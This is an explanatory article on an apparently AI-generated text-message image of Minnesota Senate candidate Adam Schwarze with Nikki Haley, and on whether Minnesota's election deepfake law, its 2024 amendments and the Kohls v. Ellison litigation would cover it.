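# The AI image of Adam Schwarze and Minnesota's election deepfake law

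## What was the text message about Adam Schwarze?

A text message in Minnesota's 2026 US Senate race attacked Adam Schwarze, a former Navy SEAL seeking the Republican nomination. It carried an apparently AI-generated picture of him with Nikki Haley, who had served as Donald Trump's ambassador to the United Nations and later ran against him for the 2024 presidential nomination. The message drew attention to section 609.771 of the state's statutes, a 2023 law that made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes in order to influence an election. A deepfake is realistic fabricated media, today usually made with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something the person never said or did. Whether the law forbids such a picture depends on how realistic it looked, when it was sent and who may enforce the ban. There is also a dispute over whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

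### One news report

Almost everything public about the Schwarze message comes from one short article, *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026), published on 16 April by FOX 9, a Twin Cities television station. A former state senator and a city council member in Lakeville, a suburb south of Minneapolis, had complained about the message on social media. FOX 9 did not report their names or parties, or whether they had cited the deepfake law or only objected to the picture.

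The station then asked "a couple of legislators" who had worked to pass the law, again without naming them. They agreed that the ban did not cover this message, because they thought the picture looked like a caricature rather than a real scene.

Nobody has publicly identified the sender, and nothing published shows whether it was a campaign, a political committee or a private person. It is also unknown how many people received the text or how the sender chose them. FOX 9's report is consistent with a text to a few thousand party activists or to every likely Republican voter in the state, which would be quite different political acts. FOX 9 dated its story but not the message.

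The picture is also poorly documented. In a caption on its page, FOX 9 called it an "AI-generated campaign image", but did not explain how it knew this or name an image generator. The station did not describe the scene beyond saying that the two politicians were in it, so readers cannot tell what they were doing. Only the legislators described the picture's style.

FOX 9 also did not report whether the message carried a disclaimer saying who paid for it or a label identifying the image as AI-generated. A reporter may leave such details out of a short story, so their absence from the article is weak evidence that the message lacked them. The objectors' posts might settle some of these points, but they have not turned up. The article included no comment from Schwarze or any of his rivals, and no later public reply from them has been found.

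The article reports that the message criticized Schwarze but doesn't quote it or describe the criticism. The choice of Haley, however, is meaningful to anyone who knows how Minnesota Republicans pick their candidates.

### Delegates in May, voters in August

The Senate seat was open because the incumbent, Tina Smith, was retiring. Smith belongs to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's Democratic party. Both major parties in the state choose their candidates in two steps. First, delegates at a state convention vote on the party's official endorsement. Then, in August, voters choose the nominee in a primary. A candidate who loses at the convention can still run in the primary, and whoever wins the primary appears on the November ballot, endorsed or not.

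A Republican candidate needed the votes of 60 percent of the delegates, according to Axios' *Minnesota Republicans battle for key endorsements in statewide races* (2026). In a crowded field, nobody is likely to reach 60 percent on the first ballot, so the delegates vote repeatedly as weaker candidates drop out and their supporters move to someone else. Being an acceptable second choice therefore matters a good deal, and an attack that makes a candidate unacceptable to other candidates' supporters could hurt him even if he kept all of his own.

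The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Who has early momentum in the GOP race for Minnesota governor?* (2025) described the endorsement as a possible source of extra resources and an edge in the primary. Republican primary voters have usually backed the delegates' choice. Tim Pawlenty's 2018 campaign is the standard example of the risk of skipping the endorsement process. Pawlenty, a former two-term governor, skipped it and lost the primary despite having far better name recognition and fundraising than his opponent.

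Custom adds to the pressure on candidates, many of whom promise to "abide by" the endorsement, meaning they will drop out if the delegates choose someone else. Delegates tend to reward the promise. Schwarze made it, as did Royce White, a former professional basketball player and the party's 2024 Senate nominee. Michele Tafoya, a former sideline reporter for televised football, refused, saying she wanted a broader electorate to weigh in. Some delegates took her refusal as disrespect, according to the Miami Herald's *Michele Tafoya courts wary GOP activists in Minnesota Senate run* (2026), a syndicated story from that spring.

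Republicans disagree about whether this is a sensible way to choose a candidate. After the convention, Schwarze defended it in the Miami Herald's *How a convention meant to unify Minnesota Republicans left them more divided* (2026), arguing that it stops people with fame and campaign money who "don't represent our party values" from easily becoming the party's standard bearers. Dave Osmek, a former state senator who had chaired the party's 2022 convention, complained in the same story that a "very very small fringe group" had a stranglehold on the process and called for a primary to replace it. Both men were describing a process in which a small group of committed activists holds much of the power. Those activists are an obvious audience for anyone who wants to influence the contest in April, but it is unknown whether the Schwarze message went to them.

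### The contest for the delegates

Six candidates were still seeking the endorsement when the convention met. Schwarze, Tafoya and White led the field. David Hann, a former chairman of the state party, and Tom Weiler, a retired Navy officer, had also been in the race at some point.

Tafoya had most of the conventional advantages, but she had a harder time with delegates. The Miami Herald story reported that she had raised more in 2026 than all her Republican rivals combined. The campaign arm of U.S. Senate Republicans supported her, and her own campaign promoted a poll that put her 30 points ahead in a primary. But she supported access to abortion up to 12 weeks of pregnancy and had once been skeptical of Trump. Her positions made her the most moderate candidate in the race, and her opponents routinely attacked her for it.

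The delegates leaned the other way. They came disproportionately from rural and exurban areas, often disliked the party establishment in both Minnesota and Washington, and were closer to Trump's Make America Great Again movement than the wider electorate was. In 2024 they had endorsed White, who had ties to the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, over a more traditional Republican. White lost the general election by nearly 16 points. In 2026 he faced allegations of domestic abuse, which many political operatives thought gave Schwarze an opening.

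Schwarze was a newcomer few voters knew. He set out to win the party's Trump-loving base and presented himself as "uncompromising", according to Chen (2026), in *Former Navy Seal wins GOP endorsement in crowded race for Senate*. By the morning of the convention, Axios was reporting that he was the frontrunner for the endorsement, although he lagged in fundraising.

### Why a picture with Nikki Haley could hurt

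Schwarze had a real link to Haley, which was awkward for a candidate with that pitch. He had donated to her presidential campaign, and Tafoya had criticized him for it, Chen reported on the night of the endorsement. Chen did not give the amount or date of the donation, or say when Tafoya raised it, so her criticism may have come before or after the text message. The criticism does not connect her to the message, and no report ties Tafoya, her campaign or any other candidate to the sender.

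The donation makes the picture easier to understand. The invented scene of Schwarze with Haley may have been meant to illustrate a true and damaging fact about him, although this remains an inference without the words of the text. The donation doesn't show that the two met, and no available report says whether they ever did, let alone posed together. This matters because the law is against depicting things that never happened.

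Ties to Haley were also a liability that same spring in the Republican race for governor. Kristin Robbins, a state representative from Maple Grove, had worked for Haley's 2024 campaign in Minnesota. In February 2024, she told an interviewer that she was "not going to hide" her support from voters. A year later, when Robbins was considering a run for Smith's Senate seat, Eberwein (2025) reported in *Potential Minnesota GOP Senate candidate deleted pro-Nikki Haley posts* that a series of posts praising Haley had disappeared from Robbins's X account, including posts celebrating Haley's entry into the race and her victory in Washington, D.C. Robbins's office did not answer a question about why she had deleted them.

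Robbins ran for governor instead, and the Minnesota Star Tribune reported in December 2025 that some delegates were scrutinizing her over her work for Haley. In a straw poll of more than 300 party activists that month, she received 13 votes, against 93 for the winner, Kendall Qualls. Her work for Haley was probably not the only reason for that gap. The paper also counted among her difficulties that she was competing with Qualls and Lisa Demuth, the speaker of the state House, for the same center-right supporters. Still, the report shows that some delegates held a Haley connection against a candidate only four months before the Schwarze message appeared in the news.

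The quarrel between Haley and Trump had outlasted the 2024 campaign. In August 2026 they were backing opposing candidates for a Senate seat in South Carolina, and the Washington Examiner's *Nikki Haley goes all in for Ralph Norman* treated the contest as a revival of their "bitter" presidential primary. To a delegate loyal to Trump, a photograph with Haley could suggest that a candidate had sided with her.

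This evidence indicates that a Haley connection was a recognized weakness among the people who controlled the endorsement, and that at least one of Schwarze's opponents thought it worth mentioning. It does not measure the picture's effect. No poll asked delegates about the picture, and there is no way to know how many saw it.

### The endorsement and the primary

The Republican convention opened in Duluth on 29 May, six weeks after the FOX 9 story. Schwarze led from the first ballot, where he took just under 39 percent, with Tafoya second and White third, according to MPR News' *Senate candidates make their case for Minnesota GOP endorsement* (2026). He passed the endorsement threshold on the sixth ballot that night, with 62.6 percent to Tafoya's 31.8 (Lakeland News, 2026). "We don't have to compromise on this race," he told the delegates in his acceptance speech, as quoted in MPR News' *Minnesota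 political conventions 2026* (2026).

After the party endorsed Schwarze, Tafoya went on to the primary, as she had said she would. Alpha News reported that White did too, despite his earlier pledge to drop out. Trouble with the convention's electronic voting devices also cast doubt on the endorsement for governor, and the state chairman, Alex Plechash, released the candidates in that race from their promises to abide by it. Plechash stood by the vote count and said the party would still support Schwarze with its money and organization. Schwarze called the process a good one but admitted to an "unsettled feeling" afterwards.

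On 11 August primary voters overruled the delegates. CBS News projected that Tafoya had won the nomination over a large field that included Schwarze. The Associated Press called the race with 15 percent of the vote counted. The Washington Examiner's *Michele Tafoya wins Minnesota Republican Senate primary, setting up high-stakes November race* gave the partial count at that point as 51 percent for Tafoya, 22 for Schwarze, 9 for White and 6 for Weiler.

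MPR News' *Schwarze says he won't back Tafoya for U.S. senator* reports that, before the polls closed, Schwarze complained that national Republicans had worked against him and that he had been shut out of a debate at Farmfest, an annual farm show where Minnesota candidates appear. If he lost, he said, it would be because he "couldn't compete against the D.C. Goliath". In the reported remarks, he did not mention the text message or the picture with Haley.

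No evidence links the Schwarze message to either result. It did not prevent the endorsement, though it could have cost him support on the early ballots without anyone noticing. In the primary, Tafoya had more money, was well known from years on television and had the backing of her party's Senate campaign arm, so the effect of one text message from April would be very hard to detect.

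## What does Minnesota's election deepfake law forbid?

Section 609.771 makes it a crime to spread a realistic fake of a person, without that person's consent, in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies only at certain times in the political calendar (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, official 2025 text). A prosecutor would have to prove every element, so a message like the one about Schwarze could fall outside the law for any of several reasons.

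The legislature passed the law in 2023 and amended it in 2024. A federal appeals court has described the amendments incompletely, and what it left out affects how the law applies to a message sent in April.

### The definition of a deepfake

An item must meet two conditions to count as a deepfake. It must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the depicted person said or did what it shows, when they did not. Its production must also have depended substantially on "technical means" rather than on another person's skill at impersonation. A comedian's impersonation of Schwarze, however convincing, would therefore not be a deepfake, while a computer-generated picture of him would easily meet the technical condition.

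The statute does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", so a picture made by hand in ordinary photo-editing software could qualify as a deepfake if it were realistic enough. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), a one-page guide, describes deepfakes more narrowly than the law does, as the product of "tools powered by artificial intelligence". A court judging the Schwarze picture would therefore need to know only that someone made it by technical means, not whether they used an AI tool.

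The law's definition of a deepfake covers video, film, sound recordings, photographs and electronic images, so a still picture in a text message can count as a deepfake.

A genuine photograph with a misleading caption is not a deepfake, because the person really did what the photograph shows. Edited footage is harder to classify. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 3550* (2024), a bill to amend the section, would have widened the definition to include realistic material that gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" of speech or conduct than the unaltered original would. The final law does not include that language. An edit that makes a person appear to say something they never said may still meet the existing definition, but one that only shifts the emphasis of real remarks probably does not.

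### Spreading it, knowingly and for a purpose

The law makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake or to enter into "a contract or other agreement" to disseminate one. A company that agrees to text a deepfake to voters might therefore break the law, as might the client who hired it. Making a deepfake is not a crime under this section, so a designer who generates a picture and keeps it does not violate it.

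The election deepfake law does not define "disseminate" or set a minimum audience. The Secretary of State's guide applies the law to anyone who "widely shares" a deepfake, but "widely" is not in the statute. A different part of the 2023 act, on sexual deepfakes, defines dissemination to include distribution to a single person other than the one depicted. That definition applies only to its own section, though a court might look to it for guidance. If a court followed it, the unknown number of people who received the Schwarze message would not matter much to guilt.

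The person spreading the item must know that it is a deepfake or act "with reckless disregard about whether" it is one. In criminal law, recklessness generally means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. Someone who made or ordered the picture would know where it came from. A party activist who passed it on believing it was a real photograph would probably not be guilty.

The crime also requires that the "depicted individual", the person who appears to be doing something they did not do, did not consent to the dissemination. A fabricated scene of Schwarze with Haley could have two depicted individuals. The statute uses the singular, so it is unclear what would happen if only one of them had consented. No report suggests that either Schwarze or Haley consented.

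The law requires an intent either to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election. A flattering deepfake, such as an invented video of a popular governor endorsing someone, can therefore break the law too. The prosecutor does not have to show that the deepfake changed any votes. Schwarze counted as a candidate because the definition includes anyone who seeks nomination or election to a federal office.

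Finally, section 609.771 forbids disseminating a deepfake only in the 90 days before a party nominating convention or after absentee voting begins for a primary or general election.

### No exception for parody or labels

The section's only exemption protects a broadcaster or cable television system that carries a deepfake produced by a candidate, if federal law requires the station to carry it. Federal law obliges broadcasters to air some candidate advertising and bars them from censoring it, so without the exemption the state could prosecute a station for obeying federal law. The exemption does not protect the candidate who made the ad or the sender of a text message.

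The bill SF 3550 would have exempted websites, social media platforms, newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services whose only role was to distribute a prohibited political ad. The legislature enacted only the narrower clause for broadcasters and cable systems.

The election deepfake law has no exception for parody or satire, and no rule that protects senders from prosecution if they add a prescribed disclaimer. By contrast, the same 2023 act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, includes long lists of exceptions in its provisions on sexual deepfakes. A person sued over a sexual deepfake can avoid liability if, among other conditions, the image relates to a matter of public interest and the person clearly identified it as a deepfake. The criminal provision on sexual deepfakes also has a public-interest exception, and it protects internet services, mobile carriers and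 broadband providers from liability for what other people send.

None of that applies to the election crime. The immunity clause covers only the section on sexual images. The Minnesota House's news article *House passes plan to deep-six some deep fake activity* describes the bill as establishing immunity for "internet service and similar providers", which could be read as covering election deepfakes too. Any protection for a platform or phone company that carried an election deepfake would have to come from another source, such as federal law.

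The law has no parody exception, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) held that the law's definition of a deepfake excludes true parody, because nobody could reasonably take it for fact. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents the two challengers who sued over the law, disputes how courts have applied this reasoning to videos labeled as parody. It argues that the ban depends only on how realistic the video is, so a title outside the video should make no difference.

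Under the courts' reading, a label is important evidence of what a reasonable person would believe, but it protects the sender less than a safe harbor would. The statute has no standard wording that a sender could print under the picture to be sure of staying within the law. If the label were small or ambiguous, a judge or jury would have to decide what a reasonable person would believe.

### What changed in 2024

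The Minnesota Legislature amended the law in *Chapter 112--H.F.No. 4772*, a long elections bill that shows both the struck and the added words. The amendments kept the definition of a deepfake but changed much of the surrounding text.

| Provision | 2023 law (chapter 58) | After 2024 (chapter 112) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a deepfake | Realistic fake made by technical means | Unchanged |
| What the sender must know | Knows or reasonably should know that the item is a deepfake | Knows, or acts with reckless disregard about whether, the item is a deepfake |
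| Timing | Within 90 days before an election | Within 90 days before a party nominating convention, or after absentee voting opens before a primary or general election |
| Consent and purpose | No consent; intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | Unchanged |
| Exemption | None | Broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's deepfake |
| Jail terms and fines | Three tiers | Unchanged |
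| Loss of office | None | Forfeiture for convicted state and local candidates, and a bar on some appointments |
| Civil court orders | Injunctions | Injunctions and other equitable relief |

In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Minnesota, ruled on the challengers' request to block the law. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that the 2024 amendments "altered only the timing and penalty provisions". That description is incomplete. The session law, Chapter 112, also replaced the words "reasonably should know that" with the recklessness standard, added the broadcaster exemption and widened the civil remedies. The legislature's lawyers noted the new mental state requirement in their summary of the act (Erickson and Stangl (2024), in *CH 112*), and the district court had listed it as one of three changes.

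The omission probably made little difference to the appeal. Colloton reasoned that the basic prohibition had not changed since 2023, so one of the challengers, state representative Mary Franson, had waited too long to ask for emergency relief. If anything, a stricter test for guilt made the law less threatening to her.

The change to a recklessness standard matters more to ordinary people who forward things. Under the 2023 wording, a jury could have convicted someone who sincerely believed a fake was real, if a more careful person would have realized the truth and the other elements were present. That wording was also hard to reconcile with the law's definition of a deepfake. A deepfake has to be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, yet the law could punish someone for failing to recognize one as fake. The recklessness standard mostly removes this problem.

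Chapter 112 replaced the 90-day period before an election with the two new periods, though both courts described the change as an expansion. The law now applies earlier in the year, because conventions come months before the primary, but it covers less of the run-up to a general election. Absentee voting in Minnesota opens 46 days before an election, so a deepfake sent 60 days before a November vote, which the 2023 ban would have covered, falls outside the current ban unless a nominating convention is also near.

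The Schwarze message raises a serious question under this law only because of the change. FOX 9 published its story 117 days before the August primary, so the message came too early for the 2023 wording, which applied only to attempts to influence an election within 90 days before the vote.

The Secretary of State's guide still gives the old 90-day period and the old "should have known" standard, so a campaign that relied on it in the spring of 2026 could have concluded that the ban did not apply in April.

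### Fines, jail and the loss of office

For most first offenders, the maximum penalty is 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. An offender who intended to cause violence or bodily harm faces up to 364 days, $3,000 or both. Anyone who breaks the law again within five years of an earlier conviction under the section faces up to five years, $10,000 or both. *Act Summary Chapter 58* (Johnson and Davis, 2023) classifies the three offenses as a misdemeanor, a gross misdemeanor and a felony, respectively. The five-year sentence applies only to repeat offenders, though news coverage sometimes gives it as the penalty for spreading an election deepfake.

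Under a penalty added in 2024, a court that convicts a candidate for state or local office must also declare that the candidate has forfeited the nomination or office, which could be much worse for a politician than a $1,000 fine. The wording of section 609.771 gives the judge no discretion, but a related statute, section 211B.17, lists circumstances in which a candidate keeps the nomination or office. Section 211B.17 also covers an offense that another person commits with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance", so a candidate for the state legislature could lose a nomination over a deepfake that an aide sent, if the candidate knew about it.

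A US Senate candidate convicted under the law would not lose the nomination. SF 3550 originally applied forfeiture to any "candidate", a term that includes people running for federal office, but the enacted section narrowed this to "a candidate for state or local office". Legislators probably made the change because a state law that stripped a senator of a seat over a misdemeanor conviction would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The US Constitution sets the qualifications for members of Congress and makes each chamber the judge of its own members' elections, and the Supreme Court has held that states cannot add qualifications.

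Chapter 112 also inserted a reference to section 609.771 into the general forfeiture statute, which refers only to "a candidate". Someone could argue that this broader wording covers federal races, but the more specific limit in section 609.771 and the constitutional problem both weigh against that reading.

Federal candidates still face the jail terms and fines. The law also bars a convicted state or local candidate "or other individual" from later being appointed to certain offices whose qualifications the Minnesota legislature controls. Read literally, that phrase could cover a convicted US Senate candidate or a campaign consultant, though the bar could not keep anyone out of the Senate.

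### A nearly unanimous ban, then a dispute over forfeiture

Rep. Zack Stephenson (DFL-Coon Rapids) sponsored the original bill in the House, and Sen. Erin Maye Quade (DFL-Apple Valley) was its chief author in the Senate. Stephenson told the House elections committee in February 2023 that increasingly sophisticated tools made it easier to create convincing propaganda and affect elections. The bill borrowed from laws in California and Texas, according to the Minnesota House's *Can deep fakes be regulated?*, and at that stage it covered only the last 60 days before an election.

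Paul Torkelson, the committee's lead Republican, asked whether 60 days was long enough. He said opponents with money often try to define a candidate early and could use a deepfake in that first wave of negative advertising. Stephenson replied that the number came from California and had no special significance, but that any restriction on speech had to be "narrowly tailored". He said there is no time just before an election to discover a deepfake and rebut it.

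The tension in this exchange is also present in the current law. Torkelson's concern supports a long period that starts early, and the convention window now covers part of the time he had in mind. Stephenson's argument supports a short period at the end, when a victim cannot answer. His reasoning applies well to a fake that reaches delegates the night before they vote, but less well to one that arrives 80 days before the convention, when the victim has plenty of time to reply.

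The committee spent about 20 minutes on the bill, and the Minnesota House's *Elections Finance and Policy Meeting Minutes* (2023) list no outside witnesses for it. By the time the bill reached the House floor, the period had grown to 90 days. Stephenson gave a speech there, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a one-sentence prompt, drawing laughter from both parties, according to FOX 9's *‘Deep fakes’ law will make image-altering distribution illegal without consent in Minnesota*. The House passed the bill 127 to 0 in March. After further changes, the Senate approved it 66 to 1 on 17 May, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *MN HF1370*. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 26 May, and it took effect on 1 August 2023.

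Those votes show broad support for the whole bill, but they are weaker evidence of support for the election provision alone, because the bill also outlawed sexual deepfakes, a ban few legislators would have wanted to vote against. Franson voted for the bill and later went to court to stop the state from enforcing the election provision.

Agreement broke down in 2024. A robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice had just told New Hampshire voters that they did not need to vote in the presidential primary, and Stephenson cited the need "to be aggressive in combatting deepfakes". Secretary of State Steve Simon supported Stephenson's new bill, telling the committee that AI was a "powerful amplifier" of existing threats to elections, such as disinformation, rather than a threat in itself. He knew of no comparable robocall in Minnesota.

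Torkelson objected to the forfeiture clause. He said taking people off the ballot was "weaponizing this" beyond what members had contemplated when they voted for the ban a year earlier. Stephenson answered that a candidate who knowingly used illegal means to win office deserved harsh treatment. The committee rejected Torkelson's amendment to remove the enhanced penalties and approved the bill on a split voice vote, according to the Minnesota House's *Lawmaker says ‘aggressive’ action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024).

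The deepfake provisions then went into the large elections bill that became chapter 112. The House first passed that bill 69 to 62 in April, as the Minnesota House (2024) reported. The bill also created a state voting rights act and changed many rules for running elections, so the close vote did not measure support for the deepfake provisions alone. During the floor debate, Republican representative Harry Niska tried to remove the voting rights act, not the deepfake section, according to MPR News' *House OKs Minnesota elections bill addressing voter lawsuits, deep fake penalties* (2024). Walz signed the final bill on 17 May 2024.

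### No sign of a later change

The official history of section 609.771 in the 2025 statutes lists only acts from 2023 and 2024, so the legislature did not amend it in 2025. In 2026 the legislature passed two election bills. The changes Ballotpedia (2026) listed for the larger one, HF 4240, concern matters such as absentee voting records and a ban on candidates betting on elections, not deepfakes. The Senate gave it final approval on 13 May, a month after the FOX 9 story, and a new criminal rule could not have applied retroactively to a message sent in April.

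Another Minnesota law on AI-made images, which took effect on 1 August 2026, targets "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. It is unrelated to campaigns. The AI company X.AI has sued to block the law, and a federal court refused to suspend it while the case continues, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

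## Was the image realistic enough to be a deepfake?

If the Schwarze picture was "more of a cartoonist caricature", as FOX 9 paraphrased the legislators, they were very probably right that the ban did not cover it. The law applies only to fakes that would convince a reasonable person, so it does not cover a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph, even if the drawing is unfair.

Their argument depends entirely on the picture's style. Some fakes are unbelievable because of what they show, but two Republican politicians standing together is ordinary. Nothing in such a scene would make a recipient suspect it was invented, especially if they had heard about Schwarze's donation to Haley's campaign.

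### How much the legislators' opinion counts

Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law after passing it. A member who comments three years later speaks for one person, not for the whole legislature that voted on the statute's words, and may have a current dispute in mind. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that such comments are not a legitimate tool for interpreting a statute.

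That case concerned a federal law. Minnesota has its own statute on interpretation, section 645.16, which requires judges to follow clear wording. If the wording is unclear, they may consider the "contemporaneous legislative history", the record from the time of passage. They may also consider "legislative and administrative interpretations", but a court probably wouldn't count a couple of legislators' remarks to a television reporter as one.

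The legislators were mostly judging a picture rather than explaining a phrase in the law, and their work on the bill gave them no special authority on whether the image looked real.

The debates of 2023 offer better support for their view. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (2024), which opened the lawsuit against the ban, recounts an exchange in the Senate elections committee. A senator named Matthews asked whether the bill was limited to things that were "über realistic" or might also cover "cartoon creations" and *Saturday Night Live* sketches. Maye Quade, the bill's chief author, answered that it was not aimed at "the lampooning of candidates". She said it was meant for fabrications that "people can't look at and tell" are false.

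Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law* (2024) argues instead that Maye Quade reassured fans of the show only because its performers impersonate politicians in person, which the definition excludes. She did give that reason, but the complaint, filed by the same lawyers, also records her broader one.

The challengers also pointed to an amendment that the House rejected. Rep. Anne Neu Brindley, a Republican, had proposed exempting most still images, and she said "cartoonish" ones would then be "within-bounds". The challengers argued that by rejecting the amendment, the House voted to leave such pictures open to prosecution. But the amendment would also have exempted convincing fake photographs, and Stephenson opposed it for that reason. He cited pictures of a former president being arrested, apparently the AI images of Trump that the journalist Eliot Higgins had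 posted ten days earlier. A member could have voted against the amendment because of those pictures and still believed that the bill didn't outlaw cartoons.

### Would a reasonable person take it for a photograph?

The law's "reasonable person" is an imagined ordinary viewer, neither unusually gullible nor an expert in image forensics. At a criminal trial, a jury would normally decide what that viewer would believe, and would have to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

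The statute's wording is clumsy here. Read literally, it describes a viewer who believes that the item shows something a person "did not in fact" do, which means a viewer who recognizes the fake. The courts and both sides in the lawsuit have sensibly taken it to mean a viewer who is fooled. Defending the law on appeal, the state said the ban applied only where a reasonable viewer would be deceived, according to Mealey's *Minnesota Officials Defend Political Deepfake Law From Speech Challenge* (2025).

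Two items from the lawsuit show how a judge might apply the test. One was an image from the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, of Governor Walz waving so hard that his arms flew off. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota was "quite confident" that no reasonable person would believe it. The other was a mock campaign ad by Christopher Kohls, an online commentator who posts as Mr Reagan, that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. In it, "Harris" called herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and said Joe Biden had taught her to hide her "total incompetence".

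The state argued that nobody would believe a candidate had said such things in her own ad. The judge, Laura Provinzino, disagreed about copies that circulated without a parody label. She reasoned that a claim that seems absurd in print can be much more persuasive in a deepfake. She also noted that Senator Amy Klobuchar, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the leader of the advocacy group Public Citizen had treated the unlabeled video as realistic.

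Her reasoning suggests that a convincing style can outweigh improbable content. As the legislators described it, the Schwarze picture instead showed a believable scene in an unconvincing style. The statute's test is how realistic the item is, so the legislators still have the better argument. But it is weaker than it would be for a depiction of a governor losing his arms, because a recipient could recognize the Schwarze picture as fake only from how it looked.

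In her ruling on the Harris video, Provinzino was deciding whether Franson, who had reposted it, could sue. She did not find that the video was a deepfake, because Franson needed to show only that a reasonable person "could" be fooled and that the law "arguably" applied. The law's definition of a deepfake requires that a reasonable person "would" be fooled, so a prosecutor would have to prove more about the Schwarze picture than Franson had to show about the video.

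Evidence from recipients would help a jury, as the politicians' reactions helped Provinzino. FOX 9 did not report whether the former senator or the Lakeville council member ever thought the picture was a photograph. Even if one of them did, that would not be decisive. The challengers complained that realism is "a spectrum, not a binary", and that what convinces one reasonable person will not convince another. They are right that the law doesn't specify how many viewers must be fooled. That is normal for a reasonable-person test, though it is harder to accept when someone who guesses wrong about a political message faces a criminal conviction.

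### The size of the screen and the words around the picture

Most people would have seen the Schwarze picture on a phone, perhaps for a second or two and only a few inches wide. At that size, they could miss waxy skin or a badly formed hand that might be obvious on a computer monitor. The statute does not specify whether the reasonable person glances at the image or enlarges it and studies the details.

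The first approach fits the purpose of the law better, because the harm from an election deepfake depends on the conditions in which voters see it. It also fits how the courts treated Kohls's video, since they considered its title and a notice on its YouTube page, neither of which was part of the recording. Judges who consider the web page around a video should also consider the phone on which voters view a picture.

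The same logic applies to the message's text, which nobody has published. A line such as "Look who we caught together" would encourage the recipient to take a fairly realistic picture as genuine, while "Picture these two in Washington" would suggest that the scene was imagined. But the prosecution could not rely on a caption alone, because the item itself must be realistic. A cartoon would not qualify, whatever its caption said.

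A recipient's existing beliefs could also matter. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communications professor who gave evidence for the state, wrote that viewers are "less likely to question" a deepfake that matches their expectations. The challengers quoted that line against the state in their reply memorandum. It seems to apply to a delegate who already suspected Schwarze of sympathy for Haley. But Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration because it cited sources that an AI chatbot had invented, so his statement is little more than a plausible hypothesis here.

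### How well people recognize AI pictures

Experiments give some idea of how well an ordinary viewer would judge a more polished version of the picture. *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, analyzed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments about whether a picture was real or AI-generated. They were right 62 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and did better with portraits of people than with landscapes.

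AI-generated faces can be harder to spot than that result suggests. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces*, tested 664 people on real and AI-generated faces. Without training, participants of ordinary ability identified only 31 percent of the AI faces as fake, which is worse than guessing. People with an exceptional memory for faces identified 41 percent. Among participants given about five minutes of training, the figures were 51 and 64 percent. The AI faces didn't depict real people, though, whereas many Minnesota Republicans know what Nikki Haley looks like and might notice if her face were slightly wrong.

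In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) showed 450 AI images and 149 real photographs to 50,444 participants. How accurately participants told them apart was affected by how long the image stayed on the screen, how complex the scene was, and whether a person had hand-picked the AI image. Someone preparing a campaign text can generate dozens of pictures and send the best one to people who will only glance at it.

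These results probably overstate how well recipients would spot a fake. Participants in a detection experiment know that some of the pictures are fake and look for mistakes, but a person opening a text message has no such warning. Image generators have also improved since the researchers chose their material.

These figures don't settle the legal question. An accuracy of 62 percent does not mean that 38 percent of people believed the fakes, because some of the errors were real photographs that people wrongly called fake. The experiments also don't cast doubt on the legislators' view of the Schwarze picture, because they tested images that imitate photographs, and viewers can recognize a caricature without forensic skill. But they do suggest that if the picture was photorealistic, a defendant could not safely argue that any sensible person would have spotted the AI.

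### Is standing beside someone "conduct"?

A realistic picture must also show "speech or conduct" to count as a deepfake. A photograph rarely shows speech, so the case would depend on whether appearing beside Haley counts as conduct, a word the statute does not define.

In 2023, Neu Brindley argued that speech or conduct can be hard to infer from a photo and that printed material has "a lot more gray area" than audio or video, Saadeh reported in *MN House Passes HF1370*. According to the challengers' complaint, she showed the House real campaign ads in which candidates appeared to shred a page marked "campaign promises" or to hold a finger to their lips. Her amendment would have exempted an edited photograph unless a recording of fabricated speech or conduct accompanied it.

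Stephenson replied that the bill's standard was already clear because it covered only an item that "appears to authentically depict" something that had not happened. The final law replaced that phrase with the reasonable-person test. When a member asked about still images again in May, Stephenson confirmed that the bill covered them. A still picture can therefore show conduct, but the debate did not settle which poses qualify.

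A prosecutor could argue that posing for a photograph is a deliberate act, and a meaningful one between politicians, because candidates seek out some people for pictures and avoid others. A picture of Schwarze shaking Haley's hand, putting an arm around her or joining her on a stage would show him doing something voters would care about. Stephenson's own example also helps the prosecution, because if a picture of a man being arrested counts, the conduct need not be very active.

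The defense could answer that merely being near someone is not conduct, and that courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Elizabeth Nolan Brown warned in *Minnesota 'Acting as a Ministry of Truth' With Anti-Deep Fake Law* (2024) that the statute could cover an AI picture of a candidate in front of an American flag. The prosecution's argument might lead to that result, since it is hard to explain why standing next to Haley would be conduct but standing next to a flag would not.

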